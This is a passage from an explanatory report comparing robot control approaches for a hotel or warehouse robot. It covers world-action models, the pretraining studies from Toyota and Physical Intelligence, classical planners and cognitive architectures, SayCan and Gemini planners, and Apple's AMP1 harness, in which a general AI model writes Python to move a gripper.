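| Behaviour cloning | Current images and instruction | Movement |
| Video generation | Current images and instruction | Future images |
| Forward dynamics | Current images, instruction and movement | Future images |
| Inverse dynamics | Current images, instruction and future images | Movement |

A standard VLA uses only behaviour cloning, while a WAM combines it with one or more of the others. Most WAMs predict a compressed form of the images. Prediction appeals to developers because a model can learn it from ordinary video. A recording of a person making a bed shows how sheets move, even though it contains no robot commands.

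Predicting future images can also help a robot while it works. Tang and colleagues built two pairs of models. In each pair, only one model could use the predicted images when choosing movements. On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test that varies conditions such as lighting, camera angle and layout, access to the predictions raised success by about 16 percentage points in one pair and 15 in the other. But on a simulated test with familiar conditions, access lowered success by about two and four points.

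The researchers then corrupted the content of the predicted images, which hardly affected success, but reversing the images' order reduced it by 24 to 32 points under changed conditions. The models seem to rely more on the order of events than on an accurate picture of the future.

These results favour a WAM where conditions vary and a simpler policy where they don't, but they come from simulation. The team used recordings from real robots only to compare predicted movements with recorded ones. Tang and colleagues also cite a comparison in which WAMs responded more slowly than VLAs and still struggled with changes in geometry.

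### What pretraining saved in Toyota's study

A foundation model costs a lot to build, so a buyer should ask what the pretraining adds. To test this, the TRI LBM Team pretrained one model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including demonstrations of more than 500 of the team's own tasks, and then fine-tuned copies for individual tasks. It compared each copy with a network of the same design trained only on that task.

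The team ran about 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The real robots were pairs of arms at a table, and the tasks ranged from moving a kiwi fruit to coring and slicing an apple. Each policy attempted each real task 50 times under each set of conditions. The evaluators didn't know which policy they were watching, the order was random, and an overlay on the camera image helped them return the objects to the same places for every policy. This design is much more careful than those in most robotics papers.

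The fine-tuned policies did better across all tasks combined, and pretraining helped most when conditions changed. On familiar tasks under ordinary conditions, the advantage was often too small to detect. The fine-tuned policies were clearly better on two of three real tasks but only three of 16 simulated ones. When the team changed the lighting, colours and textures in simulation, the fine-tuned policies were clearly better on ten of the 16.

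It also reduced the data needed for new tasks. In simulation, a fine-tuned policy needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to match one trained from scratch. When the robot had to set a breakfast table, a policy fine-tuned on 15% of the data made more progress than one trained from scratch on all of it. The team estimates that fine-tuning requires three to five times less data overall. At that rate, the 15 hours of bed-making demonstrations would fall to between three and five.

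Pretraining did not always help. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model was never clearly better than a single-task policy in the eight real-world comparisons, and it was clearly worse in three. Fine-tuning sometimes hurt performance too. On a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in only 33.5% of trials, less often than either alternative. In 89 of the 200 trials, the robot never left its starting position.

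The absolute success rates are of little use for predicting commercial performance, because the team deliberately chose difficult tasks. The study also doesn't show how much results would vary if someone repeated the training, because its statistics treat each trained policy as fixed. The team also found that it had scaled some pretraining data incorrectly. A smaller check suggested that this error had little effect under ordinary conditions and had made the pretrained model look slightly worse under changed ones. Even so, the study is better evidence than any of the transfer claims below, because it isolates the effect of pretraining.

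The team found that more pretraining helped most when demonstrations of the new task were scarce, and that less might be enough when they were plentiful. A hotel with several quite different activities and few recordings of each therefore has more to gain from pretraining than Amazon, which can collect data from hundreds of thousands of attempts at the same bins.

### Transfer to new homes, robots and tasks

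Physical Intelligence's tests of π0.5 are the best-known evidence that a VLA can work in a new place. Black and colleagues took robots to three real homes that were absent from the training data and had them put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. They scored each trial by the share of steps completed, so a robot that moved half the dishes received about 50%, and averaged ten trials per task. They report consistent success in each home, but this score can be high even when the robot rarely finishes a task.

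The company had about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, and these supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from sources such as other robots and web images and text. In mock homes, performance generally improved as the developers added training locations, and with 104 locations the model did about as well as one whose training included the test homes.

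A hotel could record demonstrations in its own rooms, so transfer to unseen rooms may matter less to it than to a company that sells household robots. However, broad training helped even in familiar homes. Policies that learned from the test homes but had no data from other sources did significantly worse than the full model.

The remaining errors are the kind to expect in hotel rooms. The robot had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, its arm sometimes hid the spill it was meant to wipe, and the model could open and close a drawer several times while putting things away.

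A newer model from the same company is meant to transfer skills between robots. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report that it folded a T-shirt with a robot for which they had no laundry-folding data. They say it matched expert teleoperators, though the experts were trying the task on that robot for the first time. The transfer is impressive, but the skill itself was not new to the model.

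π0.7 learns from failures and clumsy attempts as well as good demonstrations. Ai and colleagues labelled the recordings with their speed, their quality on a scale of one to five and any mistakes. When the robot works, they ask for a fast attempt of the highest quality with no mistakes. A separate image model can also show π0.7 what the scene should look like a moment later, so π0.7 borrows part of the WAM approach.

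The model can also combine old skills in new tasks, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer. A person coached the robot through that task one step at a time, using spoken-style instructions. The developers can then train a higher-level policy on the coaching, so the robot can do the task alone. Somebody still has to teach the task, but this method might suit a hotel, where a housekeeper could explain a new procedure more easily than operate two robot arms.

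X Square, a Chinese robotics company, makes a broader claim for its model WALL-OSS-1.0, reporting 55.1% zero-shot success across 312 tasks. That average may include tasks at which the robot always fails, and the meaning of "zero-shot" depends on what the training data contained. A finished robot with a 55.1% success rate would be far too unreliable for a hotel. If each room required ten activities and the robot had an independent 55.1% chance of completing each one, it would finish about one room in 390. The figure is more encouraging as a starting point for fine-tuning.

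All of these transfer results come from the models' own developers, and competitors' tests can produce very different ones. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), which promotes a rival VLA, reports tests of several models on a wheeled humanoid. In one set of 18 tasks, a WALL-OSS model succeeded in about 9% of attempts on average and never completed 11 of the tasks. π0.5 averaged about 16%, and the better version of the rival averaged only 23%. These numbers don't refute the developers' claims, because the robot and tasks were different and a competitor has little reason to get the best out of someone else's model. But they do show that a headline success rate is a poor guide to how a model will perform on a buyer's own robot and job.

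### General training followed by one job

On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that adapts its models to customers' robots. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the process. A customer uploads demonstrations and starts fine-tuning on computers the company manages. The resulting model runs on a remote server and sends movement commands to the customer's robot. The customer tests the model, looks at the failures and records more demonstrations to correct them.

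Early users have tried the service on very different machines. Almond used it to train its two-armed robot to smooth the edges of spacers used to build that same robot. The result shown came after four days of repeated training and testing. Chef Robotics, which expects robots to share intelligence but keep specialised bodies, is another early user. Physical Intelligence also works directly with Actor, whose driverless wheel loader scoops material and tips it into a truck at a commercial site in Utah.

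The service removes much of the need for machine-learning expertise, but the customer still has to choose the job, build or buy the robot, collect good demonstrations and judge the results. The service also makes the robot depend on a remote server, so the robot needs a safe way to stop if the connection fails. Physical Intelligence acknowledges that some early users had network problems. The company plans to update its models quickly, so a careful customer would repeat its tests after each change. The announcement's videos show that the robots can do the work, but not how often they fail.

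Practice can further improve an adapted model. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries a task, receives a reward based on the outcome and changes its policy to increase that reward. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, a method that combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections from experts. RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest of the tasks its developers tried, which included folding laundry and making espresso.

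### Small specialists from general models

A robot that only has to insert the same plug all day may not need a large model. *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn a general policy into a small, fast one. The small policy first learns by imitating the general policy's successful attempts, or ordinary demonstrations, and then practises on the real robot. Once it is ready, it replaces the general policy.

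A second model guides the practice by estimating how far the task has progressed and how likely the attempt is to fail. These estimates can conflict. For example, pushing a misaligned plug towards its socket looks like progress but may jam it, while pulling back to realign it looks like a step backwards. The reward therefore combines the final result with changes in estimated progress, and subtracts penalties for time and estimated risk.

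The risk estimates are useful but far from certain. On simulated tasks held back from training, the model gave a failed attempt a higher risk than a successful one about 82% of the time. With only the first half of each attempt as input, it did so about 69% of the time. Tan and colleagues used 300 practice attempts for each real-robot condition, but only one training run, so luck may explain some of the differences between methods. The approach is promising for a warehouse where a robot repeats one movement thousands of times a day, but less so for a hotel task that a robot performs once per room.

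Others are trying to make practice general as well. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, let one policy practise many simulated tasks and pooled the results. They then tested it on tasks it had not practised. They compared three ways to use the experience:

- Fine-tune the policy on its successful attempts.
- Leave the policy unchanged, but train a critic to score possible actions and execute the one with the highest score.
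- Use the critic's scores to retrain the policy itself.

A critic estimates the total reward that will follow if the robot takes a given action now, with later rewards counting for less. This total is Q = r₀ + gr₁ + g²r₂ + …, averaged over possible outcomes, where each r is a reward and g is a number below 1. The critic's estimates let the policy learn from failures as well as successes.

All three methods could improve performance on unpractised tasks when the practice was varied enough. Retraining the policy with the critic worked best, and both methods that used a critic did better as the practice tasks became more varied. Variety in the movements required was especially important. Korniak and colleagues stress that the new tasks must be related to the old ones. Practice at stripping beds might help a robot make them, but there is less reason to expect it to help with emptying a bin.

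If these results hold on real robots, a company with many machines could improve all their skills together instead of paying for practice on each task separately. That would weaken one of the main reasons to keep a separate policy for every job.

### Does this count as a shift to general systems?

General training changes how developers make skills. A company that once had to start from scratch on each task can now begin with a model trained on hundreds of tasks. But the finished policy often does one job, and with FIERCE no general model remains on the robot. General training can therefore strengthen the case for narrow functions by making each one cheaper to develop and more robust.

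Some evidence suggests that the specialised stage may become less important. Ai and colleagues say that π0.7, without further training, matches specialised versions of earlier models on tasks such as making espresso. The general model did learn partly from data that specialised policies produced after being improved through reinforcement learning. If independent tests confirm the reported performance, a buyer may eventually have little reason to fine-tune a separate policy for each activity.

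Even that would not settle the original question, because the claim about general architectures mainly concerns how activities interact, and most of these studies test each task separately. π0.5 comes closest to addressing this claim because it chooses each subtask from camera images, but its developers identify limited memory as a weakness.

For the warehouse, programmed movements and task-specific policies remain a sensible choice because the work is repetitive and data is plentiful. A foundation model is more useful there when the range of items changes quickly. For the hotel, adapting a foundation model is the most plausible way to handle sheets, towels and cluttered surfaces, while an ordinary robot vacuum can clean the floor. This would provide the individual skills, but fine-tuning each one would not give the bed-making policy information about earlier events, such as the robot throwing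 away the last clean mattress cover.

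## Choosing what combines the skills into a job

Even if the hotel robot has a reliable skill for each activity, it still needs a coordinator. This part of the system chooses which skill to use, detects when one has failed and keeps track of what the robot has done. It can be anything from a list of steps to a large AI model.

One example shows how the designs differ. The robot is making the bed when a guest's phone turns up in the sheets. The hotel wants the robot to stop pulling on the sheet, put the phone on the desk, call a housekeeper and finish the bed. When the robot later wipes the desk, it must leave the phone alone. The example assumes the robot can detect the phone, because no coordinator can manage this if the cameras miss it.

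### Scripts and behaviour trees

The simplest coordinator is a script, a fixed list of skills that the robot runs in order. *Going Cognitive*, by Frasca, Han and colleagues, describes a robot that used one in FetchIt, a 2019 contest to assemble a kit of machine parts. After each grasp, the robot compared the gripper's position with the size of the part. If the gripper had closed completely, the robot had missed the part and looked for it again. When it couldn't plan or complete a movement, it tried up to five times and then went back a step.

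Retrying works when the next attempt has a good chance of success. It doesn't help with the phone, because a script that only spreads sheets would keep pulling.

A behaviour tree is more flexible. It arranges skills in branches, and each branch returns a status of success, failure or still running. Some points in the tree run their branches in sequence, while others try alternatives until one succeeds. Video-game developers popularised behaviour trees for controlling characters, and roboticists later adopted them.

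For the hotel, an engineer could put a check for belongings before the sheet-spreading skill. If the check finds an object, an alternative branch moves it and calls a housekeeper. The tree repeats its checks many times a second, so this branch can interrupt the bed-making and then let it continue. If the branch also writes "guest's phone on desk" to a shared record, the desk-wiping branch can read it.

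The engineer has to think of all this in advance. That is practical for the 42 cases that remained in the hotel room under the new working rules, and for the 48 in the warehouse. Someone can test every branch and find out exactly why the robot did what it did. Planning everything in advance becomes impractical when many activities affect one another, as in rooms where guests are staying another night.

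### Shakey and STRIPS

A planner works out the sequence of steps itself. The best-known early example is Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute built between 1966 and 1972. Shakey moved among a few rooms and pushed large blocks. It used its camera and other sensors to update a model of the rooms, computed a plan from the model, and carried the plan out, in a cycle now called sense-plan-act.

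Its planner was STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. STRIPS describes each action by its preconditions, the facts that must be true before the robot can act, and its effects, the facts that the action makes true or false. Three actions are enough for the phone:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up phone | Phone on bed; hand empty | Holding phone; bed clear | Phone on bed; hand empty |
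| Put phone on desk | Holding phone | Phone on desk; hand empty | Holding phone |
| Spread sheet | Bed clear; hand empty | Sheet spread | None |

The goal is to have the sheet spread on the bed and the phone on the desk. The robot can't spread the sheet until it clears the bed by picking up the phone. Holding the phone fills its hand, so it must also put the phone down before spreading the sheet. The planner works out this order without anyone having written a response for finding a phone while making the bed.

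A planner is a strong answer to the counting argument because an engineer describes each of the room's sixty or so actions once, and the planner combines them as the situation requires. The hard part is then searching for a combination that works. Thirty facts that can each be true or false give more than a billion possible situations. A good planner examines very few of them, but some problems still take too long.

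STRIPS also assumes that an action changes only the facts listed for it, so an engineer doesn't have to write that picking up a phone leaves the basin clean. But if the phone slides off the desk, the model still contains "phone on desk" until a sensor corrects it. Shakey's builders knew that actions could fail, so they wrote a separate program that compared the model with the plan during execution and could repeat steps or request a new plan.

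### Brooks's objection

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought the whole cycle was a mistake. Robots like Shakey worked in rooms their builders had prepared, and they depended on a central model that was hard to build from real sensor data and soon went out of date. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot should check its sensors often instead of relying on a stored one.

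Brooks set out his alternative, the subsumption architecture, in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986). The builder starts with a complete but simple robot and adds layers of behaviour. In his example, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third made it head for distant places. Every layer connects sensors to movement and runs all the time. A higher layer can override a lower one's signals, but if the higher layer fails, the robot still avoids obstacles.

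A subsumption robot would handle the first second of the phone episode well. A layer that senses something hard in the cloth could stop the arm immediately, without a plan or a model of the room. The rest is harder because the phone on the desk looks like any other object there, and the robot can't tell from its sensors alone that the phone came from the bed or that a housekeeper is on the way. A designer could add a layer that stores this information, but each addition moves the robot back towards the central model Brooks wanted to avoid.

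Brooks's approach suited machines whose next movement depends mostly on what is in front of them. He co-founded iRobot, which applied similar ideas in its Roomba vacuum cleaner.

### Three-layer designs

Many researchers concluded that robots needed both quick reactions and plans. In *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), Erann Gat described the arrangement that several groups reached. A controller connects sensors to movement and keeps almost no memory. A sequencer chooses which behaviour the controller should run and remembers what has happened. A deliberator does slow work such as planning, which requires predictions about the future.

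When the phone appears, the controller stops the arm. The sequencer records the interruption and starts the routine for lost property. If that routine doesn't fit, perhaps because the desk is covered in cups, the deliberator can plan to clear a space while the controller keeps the arm still. The robot can then plan for several seconds without delaying its reactions.

With this arrangement, an engineer still has to supply the routines, the descriptions of actions and the knowledge that a phone is valuable. Classical cognitive architectures are meant to provide one general way to store such knowledge, reason with it and add to it.

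### Soar

Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing in the early 1980s, keeps a description of the current situation in working memory. For the hotel robot, this might include "phone on bed" and "task: spread the sheet". If-then rules that match these facts propose actions, and other rules set preferences among those actions. Soar then selects an action, applies it and updates the memory.

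Sometimes the rules don't settle the choice. For example, one rule might propose spreading the sheet and another moving the phone, with no rule to rank them. In Soar, this is an impasse. Soar then creates a smaller problem, deciding which action to take, and works on it with the knowledge it has. It might simulate spreading the sheet, predict that the phone will fall, and choose to move the phone first.

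Soar then learns from the result by tracing which facts led to the conclusion and storing them as a new rule, so the next phone causes no impasse. If the reasoning used only the fact that an object was on the bed, the rule will be too broad, and the robot may start moving pillows to the desk.

Soar also has long-term memories for facts, past experiences and skills. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) proposes combining these memories with a large language model in a robot chef. The language model would translate a person's speech and supply common-sense knowledge. The Soar agent would direct the robot, check the language model's answers against its own knowledge of the kitchen, and ask a person when in doubt. The proposal is mainly a design. Lindes and Skiker report small experiments with ChatGPT and expect to rely on a simulated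 robot in the short term.

### CRAM

Researchers at the University of Bremen designed CRAM for robots from the start. *The CRAM Cognitive Architecture for Robot Manipulation in Everyday Activities* (Beetz, Kazhoyan and Vernon, 2023) begins from the fact that people give vague instructions. For example, "Fetch the milk and pour it in the glass" leaves out where the milk is, how to hold the carton and where to stand.

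CRAM has a general plan for each kind of action, such as fetching, placing or pouring. The plan contains placeholders, called designators, for missing information about actions, objects, locations and motions. CRAM fills them in while the robot works:

1. An instruction selects a general plan.
2. The plan breaks down into simpler actions, such as going, looking, reaching and gripping.
3. CRAM looks for the missing details in the plan, in its store of knowledge and in what the robot's sensors report.
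4. It can try possible movements in a detailed simulation of the robot and its surroundings, and choose those most likely to succeed.
5. The robot carries out the resulting movements.

If a housekeeper told a CRAM robot to put the phone somewhere safe, the robot could locate the phone with its camera and use a stored fact about desks to choose a safe place. The same plan could put a wet glass somewhere else. CRAM also stores records of past episodes, and Beetz and colleagues want robots to be able to explain what they are doing and why.

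CRAM depends on its stored knowledge. Before it can choose a gentler grasp for porcelain, somebody has to enter the fact that porcelain breaks or give the robot a way to learn it. Beetz and colleagues demonstrate CRAM in a kitchen, which is more like a hotel room than a warehouse bin is. A hotel would still have to check that the stored knowledge fitted its own rooms and rules.

### What the FetchIt comparison found

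A general architecture might make a robot slower or less reliable at any given job. Frasca and colleagues tested this with the robot from the FetchIt contest, where a team at the University of Massachusetts Lowell had won second prize with software built for that one task. Frasca's group replaced the script that ordered the robot's steps with DIARC, a general cognitive architecture developed at Tufts University. Both versions used the same robot and the same skills for seeing, moving and grasping.

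In a factory task set in an area three metres square, the robot collected screws, gears and gearbox parts, put them in a divided container called a caddy, and took the caddy to an inspection table. An instructor taught DIARC the steps once, in spoken English, and it stored them for later runs.

| Version | Average time per run | Average processor load | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom script | 16.15 minutes | 29.6% | 15 of 15 |
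| DIARC with speech | 16.27 minutes | 54.8% | 15 of 15, with one operator override |
| DIARC with typed instructions | 15.90 minutes | 30.2% | 15 of 15 |

The extra processor load came from the speech recogniser, and it disappeared when the instructor typed the instructions. None of the differences in time was statistically significant. But with only 15 runs of each version, the spoken version's true average could have been about a minute faster or slower.

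DIARC also made the task easier to change. The instructor asked the robot to describe how it assembled a caddy, then told it to replace the small gear with a large one. The robot described the assembly again so the instructor could check the new sequence. People can make such changes while the robot is working, without writing code.

The study is good evidence that a general coordinator need not slow down a narrow job, but much weaker evidence that a job needs one. Both versions completed every run, and both used the same built-in retries when an action failed. An engineer could also have swapped one gear for another in the custom script, and the researchers didn't compare how long the change would take in each version.

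DIARC is general only in how it combines its skills. It can arrange fetching and placing in many ways, but a new part may need a new detector or grasp. Before the tests, the researchers also had to add the relevant words to its dictionary and link them to the robot's skills.

In the hotel, if the phone made a precondition false, DIARC could stop and report the problem. A housekeeper could then explain what to do, and the robot could store the procedure. This is an advantage over a script, provided a housekeeper has time to answer.

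### Why cognitive architectures saw little commercial use

One reason, Frasca and colleagues point out, is that researchers did not design architectures such as Soar for robots. Robots produce a constant stream of sensor data, and their actions take time and can overlap. Soar needed a special interface to control a robot, and much of the perception had to happen outside Soar.

Until recently, a lack of reliable skills was probably a bigger obstacle than coordinating them. Companies with reliable skills mostly used them where they could simplify the surroundings, so a script was enough. The success of the custom FetchIt robot fits this explanation.

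Adding knowledge also took a lot of work. Older systems that learned from instructions understood only a limited form of language, so users had to learn which sentences worked. Lindes and Skiker report that a manager at a Texas Instruments chip factory in Utah asked a nearby technical university for 800 trained technicians in a year to program its robots, which the university could not provide. This is one anecdote, but it shows why a factory might want robots that its existing experts could teach.

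None of this shows that the architectures were badly designed. Language models and better policies have since reduced two of the obstacles, the effort of supplying knowledge and the lack of skills.

### SayCan

Large language models contain much of the everyday knowledge that engineers once had to enter by hand, but they may propose a sensible step that the robot can't carry out. In 2022, Google researchers addressed this problem with SayCan, described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*.

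SayCan gives each available skill two scores. A language model estimates how likely the skill is to be a useful next step, given the instruction and the steps so far. A second model, trained on the robot's experience, estimates from the camera image how likely the skill is to succeed now. SayCan multiplies the scores and runs the skill with the highest product:

score = usefulness × feasibility

With invented numbers for the phone, the calculation might look like this:

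| Skill | Usefulness | Feasibility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the phone | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Take the phone to reception | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Spread the sheet | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The robot picks up the phone. SayCan adds this step to the text and scores the skills again, repeating until the best next step is to finish.

In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of 101 instructions, and the robot completed 74% of them. In a real office kitchen, these figures fell to 81% and 60%, so the change of setting affected the language model's choices much less than the robot's movements.

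The table overstates SayCan's abilities in one respect. SayCan's language model received only text, so it would not have known about the phone unless another system mentioned it. Without that information, it would have given spreading the sheet a high usefulness score, and the feasibility score would have helped only if the phone made spreading visibly harder. SayCan also had trouble recovering when a skill failed despite a high feasibility score. Later systems added descriptions of the scene and reports of success or failure to the text, and newer models can use the images directly.

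### A slow planner with a fast policy

Many humanoids now use two AI models, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains. A reasoning model plans the steps, and a VLA turns each step into movements. This division resembles the three-layer designs, except that trained networks replace most of the hand-written routines.

Google released such a pair in September 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) described the planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, as a vision-language model that reasons about physical surroundings, uses digital tools and creates detailed plans. The VLA, Gemini Robotics 1.5, produced the movements. If the planner detected the phone, it could direct the VLA to pick it up and could also call a housekeeper through a messaging tool.

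The American company Figure chose a closer connection for Helix, which it announced in February 2025. Its slower model processes images and instructions seven to nine times a second, and a much smaller policy controls the upper body 200 times a second. The slow model sends the policy a list of numbers instead of a written step. The numbers can carry details that are hard to put into words, but people can't easily read them, so if the robot drops the phone, an engineer may find it harder to tell whether the plan or the movement was wrong. In January 2026, Figure added a third, still faster network for balance and whole-body movement in Helix 02.

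Google updated its own pair in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents the new models as a way to control a robot's whole body and let several robots work together. Google's video shows robots screwing in a light bulb and tying up a rubbish bag, but Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that Google had trained the system specifically for every task in the video. The planner may be general, but the video doesn't show that it can get good movements from the VLA for a task the VLA hasn't learned.

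The new planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, processes continuous video and can work on the next step while the robot is still moving. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers can connect it to any VLA, to a navigation program or to their own functions. One such function could require the robot to check a lost-property record before it wipes a desk. Without a record like this, the robot can use information about lost property only while it remains in the text and video available to the planner.

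Hansen and Xu also report a test of how well the planner tracks a task's progress, in which it assigned video frames to five levels of completion, from 0–20% to 80–100%. It chose the right level only 57.4% of the time, though this beat the other models in the comparison. Mistaking a half-spread sheet for a mostly spread one may do no harm, but an error would matter if it made the robot stop before tucking the sheet in.

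The planner did better at finding the moment when an event happens, such as when a cup is full, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of about a second is large when pouring coffee, though it hardly matters when making a bed. A designer would therefore leave fast reactions, such as stopping when the gripper touches something hard, to the policy or a simple controller, as Gat's design did.

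### Gemini 4 Argon and Hydrogen

Google has since moved some of these abilities into its general AI models. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) reports that Argon scored 87% on ERQA, a set of questions about physical and spatial problems, and that no other leading model did better. Answering such questions helps with planning but doesn't require the model to act, wait or recover from a mistake.

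*Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a faster and cheaper model on 12 November. *Google Adds Gemini 4 Neon With Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 58 Score* (Hunt, 2026) reports that, according to Google, Hydrogen brings the special skills of Gemini Robotics ER 2 into the main Gemini 4 series and outperforms ER 2 on spatial reasoning tasks from ERQA. Hunt also describes a plugin that lets Hydrogen install a robot arm's software, find its camera, calibrate it and run test movements in about ten minutes.

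These claims need confirmation. Hunt treats "Gemini 4 Neon" as a launch label for Hydrogen, while Google's *See what 14 builders are making with Gemini 4 models* lists them as separate models. If the account of Hydrogen is right, buyers may soon not need a special planning model for robots. General models can also command an arm's movements directly.

### Butter-Bench

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in real settings, published Butter-Bench in October 2025, which tests language models as coordinators by having them operate a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. The robot has no arm, so grasping failures can't obscure how well the model plans. The tasks are parts of delivering butter in an office, such as finding the package that probably contains it, noticing that the person who asked for it has moved, and waiting for someone to confirm that they have taken it.

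The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, compared with 95% for people who controlled the same robot. The models struggled most with planning routes in several stages and understanding the social side of the task. Waiting for confirmation resembles what the hotel robot must do after it calls a housekeeper about the phone.

Google's specialised planner at the time, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, scored lower than the general Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training on spatial reasoning evidently didn't give it the other abilities the errand required. All these models have had successors, so the scores shouldn't be used to judge a planner on sale now. The test is still a good template, and a hotel could run its own version with a phone, an occupied desk and a housekeeper who doesn't come.

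### The case for explicit reasoning

Mohan Sridharan, a roboticist at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the field has become too dependent on large models. His paper *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models* develops an argument he published in 2025. Robots have to make decisions with incomplete knowledge and limited computing power, in situations nobody listed in advance. They also need to revise what they know quickly and explain their decisions. He argues that large models use a lot of data and energy, learn mainly in large batches, are hard to interpret, and may make arbitrary decisions in truly new situations.

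He would keep foundation models as one tool within an architecture that also reasons explicitly. In his designs, a robot represents its surroundings at two levels of detail. At the coarse level, it uses a logic that lets it withdraw a conclusion when it learns new facts. The hotel robot could assume that a guest who has checked out has left nothing in the room, and drop that assumption when it finds the phone. At the fine level, it uses probabilities to choose movements, considering only the part of the room that matters for the current step.

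One of Sridharan's examples combines a language model with a classical planner. The language model predicts upcoming household tasks from a list of recent ones. The planner then finds actions that complete the current task and prepare for the predicted ones. For example, a hotel robot fetching clean sheets might collect towels on the same trip. He reports that this system completed tasks more accurately and efficiently than systems that used only a language model or only stored knowledge. In another project, on cooperation with unfamiliar partners, his group used about 5,000 training examples, while rival methods needed several hundred thousand.

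These results support his view, but they come from his own group. The experiments with the language model also date from 2024, and a current model might not need the same help.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made a case for the opposing view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), arguing that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built on human knowledge. Applied to robots, this suggests that hand-written facts about phones and desks will become unnecessary, because a larger model will already have learned that a phone in a hotel bed probably belongs to a guest. The reported results for Hydrogen also support this view, since a general model seems to have overtaken a planner made for robots.

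This reply is convincing about common sense, because a large model is now a better source of knowledge about what a hotel guest might leave in a bed than a list someone has to write out. It is less convincing about memory and firm rules. A model can infer that a phone is valuable, but it can't infer that this phone came from the bed an hour ago if nothing recorded the event. A better model will also break the hotel's rules less often, but the hotel may want some rules enforced every time.

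An ordinary program can do both jobs cheaply by keeping a list of guests' belongings and blocking any command to throw away or wipe over a listed item, whatever the planner proposes. This is a small part of what Sridharan recommends, and a much larger model could easily use it.

A script or behaviour tree is enough for the warehouse, since most of what the robot needs to know is visible in the bin. The hotel can start with a behaviour tree for checked-out rooms and call on a language model when the robot finds something the tree doesn't cover. Unexpected objects are normal in rooms where guests are staying, so the language model would have to do much more of the coordinating there. In either case, the record should stay outside the model so that it survives a restart and can be read by a housekeeper who takes over halfway through.

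## Using a general AI model to direct the robot throughout

A general AI model can command the hotel robot's movements itself, rather than only choosing the next skill and leaving a separate policy to carry it out. It can check the result through the cameras and decide what to do next until the task is finished. Bagherieh and colleagues call this an agentic manipulation policy. If it worked well enough, one model could do all ten activities in the hotel room and account for how they affect one another.

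A general model can direct a robot without controlling every motor. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has tested AI models that controlled robots at several levels, from setting each motor's turning force to giving broad directions to a trained policy. AMP1, which Bagherieh and colleagues at Apple published in November 2026, lies between these extremes. The model chooses where the gripper should go, and ordinary software calculates how the joints must move.

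### What the AMP1 harness supplies

AMP1 is a harness that works with different general AI models. The model controls the robot by writing short Python programs. After each program runs, the model receives the printed results and any images it asked for, then writes the next one. The programs can use three kinds of function:

- Sensing functions return camera images, the distance to each visible surface, and the position of the arm and gripper.
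- Perception functions group the measured points into objects and track them. The model can correct mistakes, such as two touching objects that the software has treated as one.
- Motion functions preview, check and execute a path for the gripper.

A path is a list of waypoints. Each one specifies the gripper's position and angle, when it should arrive, and whether it should be open or closed. Between positions p₀ and p₁, the harness calculates the gripper's position as

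p = p₀ + σ(u)(p₁ − p₀)

Here u is the fraction of time elapsed between the two waypoints, and σ(u) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the gripper has two seconds to rise from 10 to 30 cm above the table, it reaches 20 cm after one second and moves slowly near the start and end of the move. The harness rejects a path if the gripper can't reach part of it or a joint would have to move too fast.

The basic harness has no functions for grasping, pushing or placing an object, or for choosing where to hold it. It also leaves the model to determine whether a path risks a collision. The model has to write its own routines for all this, and without a memory it has to write them again in every episode.

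### Moving a plate to a bowl

In one real-robot task, the instruction was to put a bowl on a plate. The bowl lay upside down on a bin. It was too wide for the gripper, and the fingers couldn't reach under its edge. Claude Opus 5.5 solved the problem in one episode by moving the plate:

1. It worked out that the gripper could hold the plate by its rim, and that a bowl pushed off the bin could land on the plate.
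2. It gripped the plate and slid it against the side of the bin.
3. It checked that a push would send the bowl towards the plate.
4. It pushed the bowl across the bin with the open gripper until the bowl fell onto the plate.
5. It looked at the new images and confirmed that the bowl had landed there.

Nobody had given the model this method. In another episode of the same task, it pushed the bowl until the rim stuck out past the edge of the bin, then gripped the rim. This flexibility is useful, but it makes testing harder, because a robot that succeeds once may use a different method the next time. AMP1 completed the task in seven of nine trials, and in the other two the bowl rolled off the table.

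A simpler simulated episode, in which Claude had to put a banana in a bowl, shows how the model corrects itself. A preview of the first path showed the gripper touching the table, so Claude raised the grasp slightly. After it lifted the banana, the gripper's fingers had closed further than before, which suggested that the banana had slipped or turned. Claude located the bowl again, estimated how far the banana now hung below the gripper, and carried it high enough to clear the rim. The episode took eight programs.

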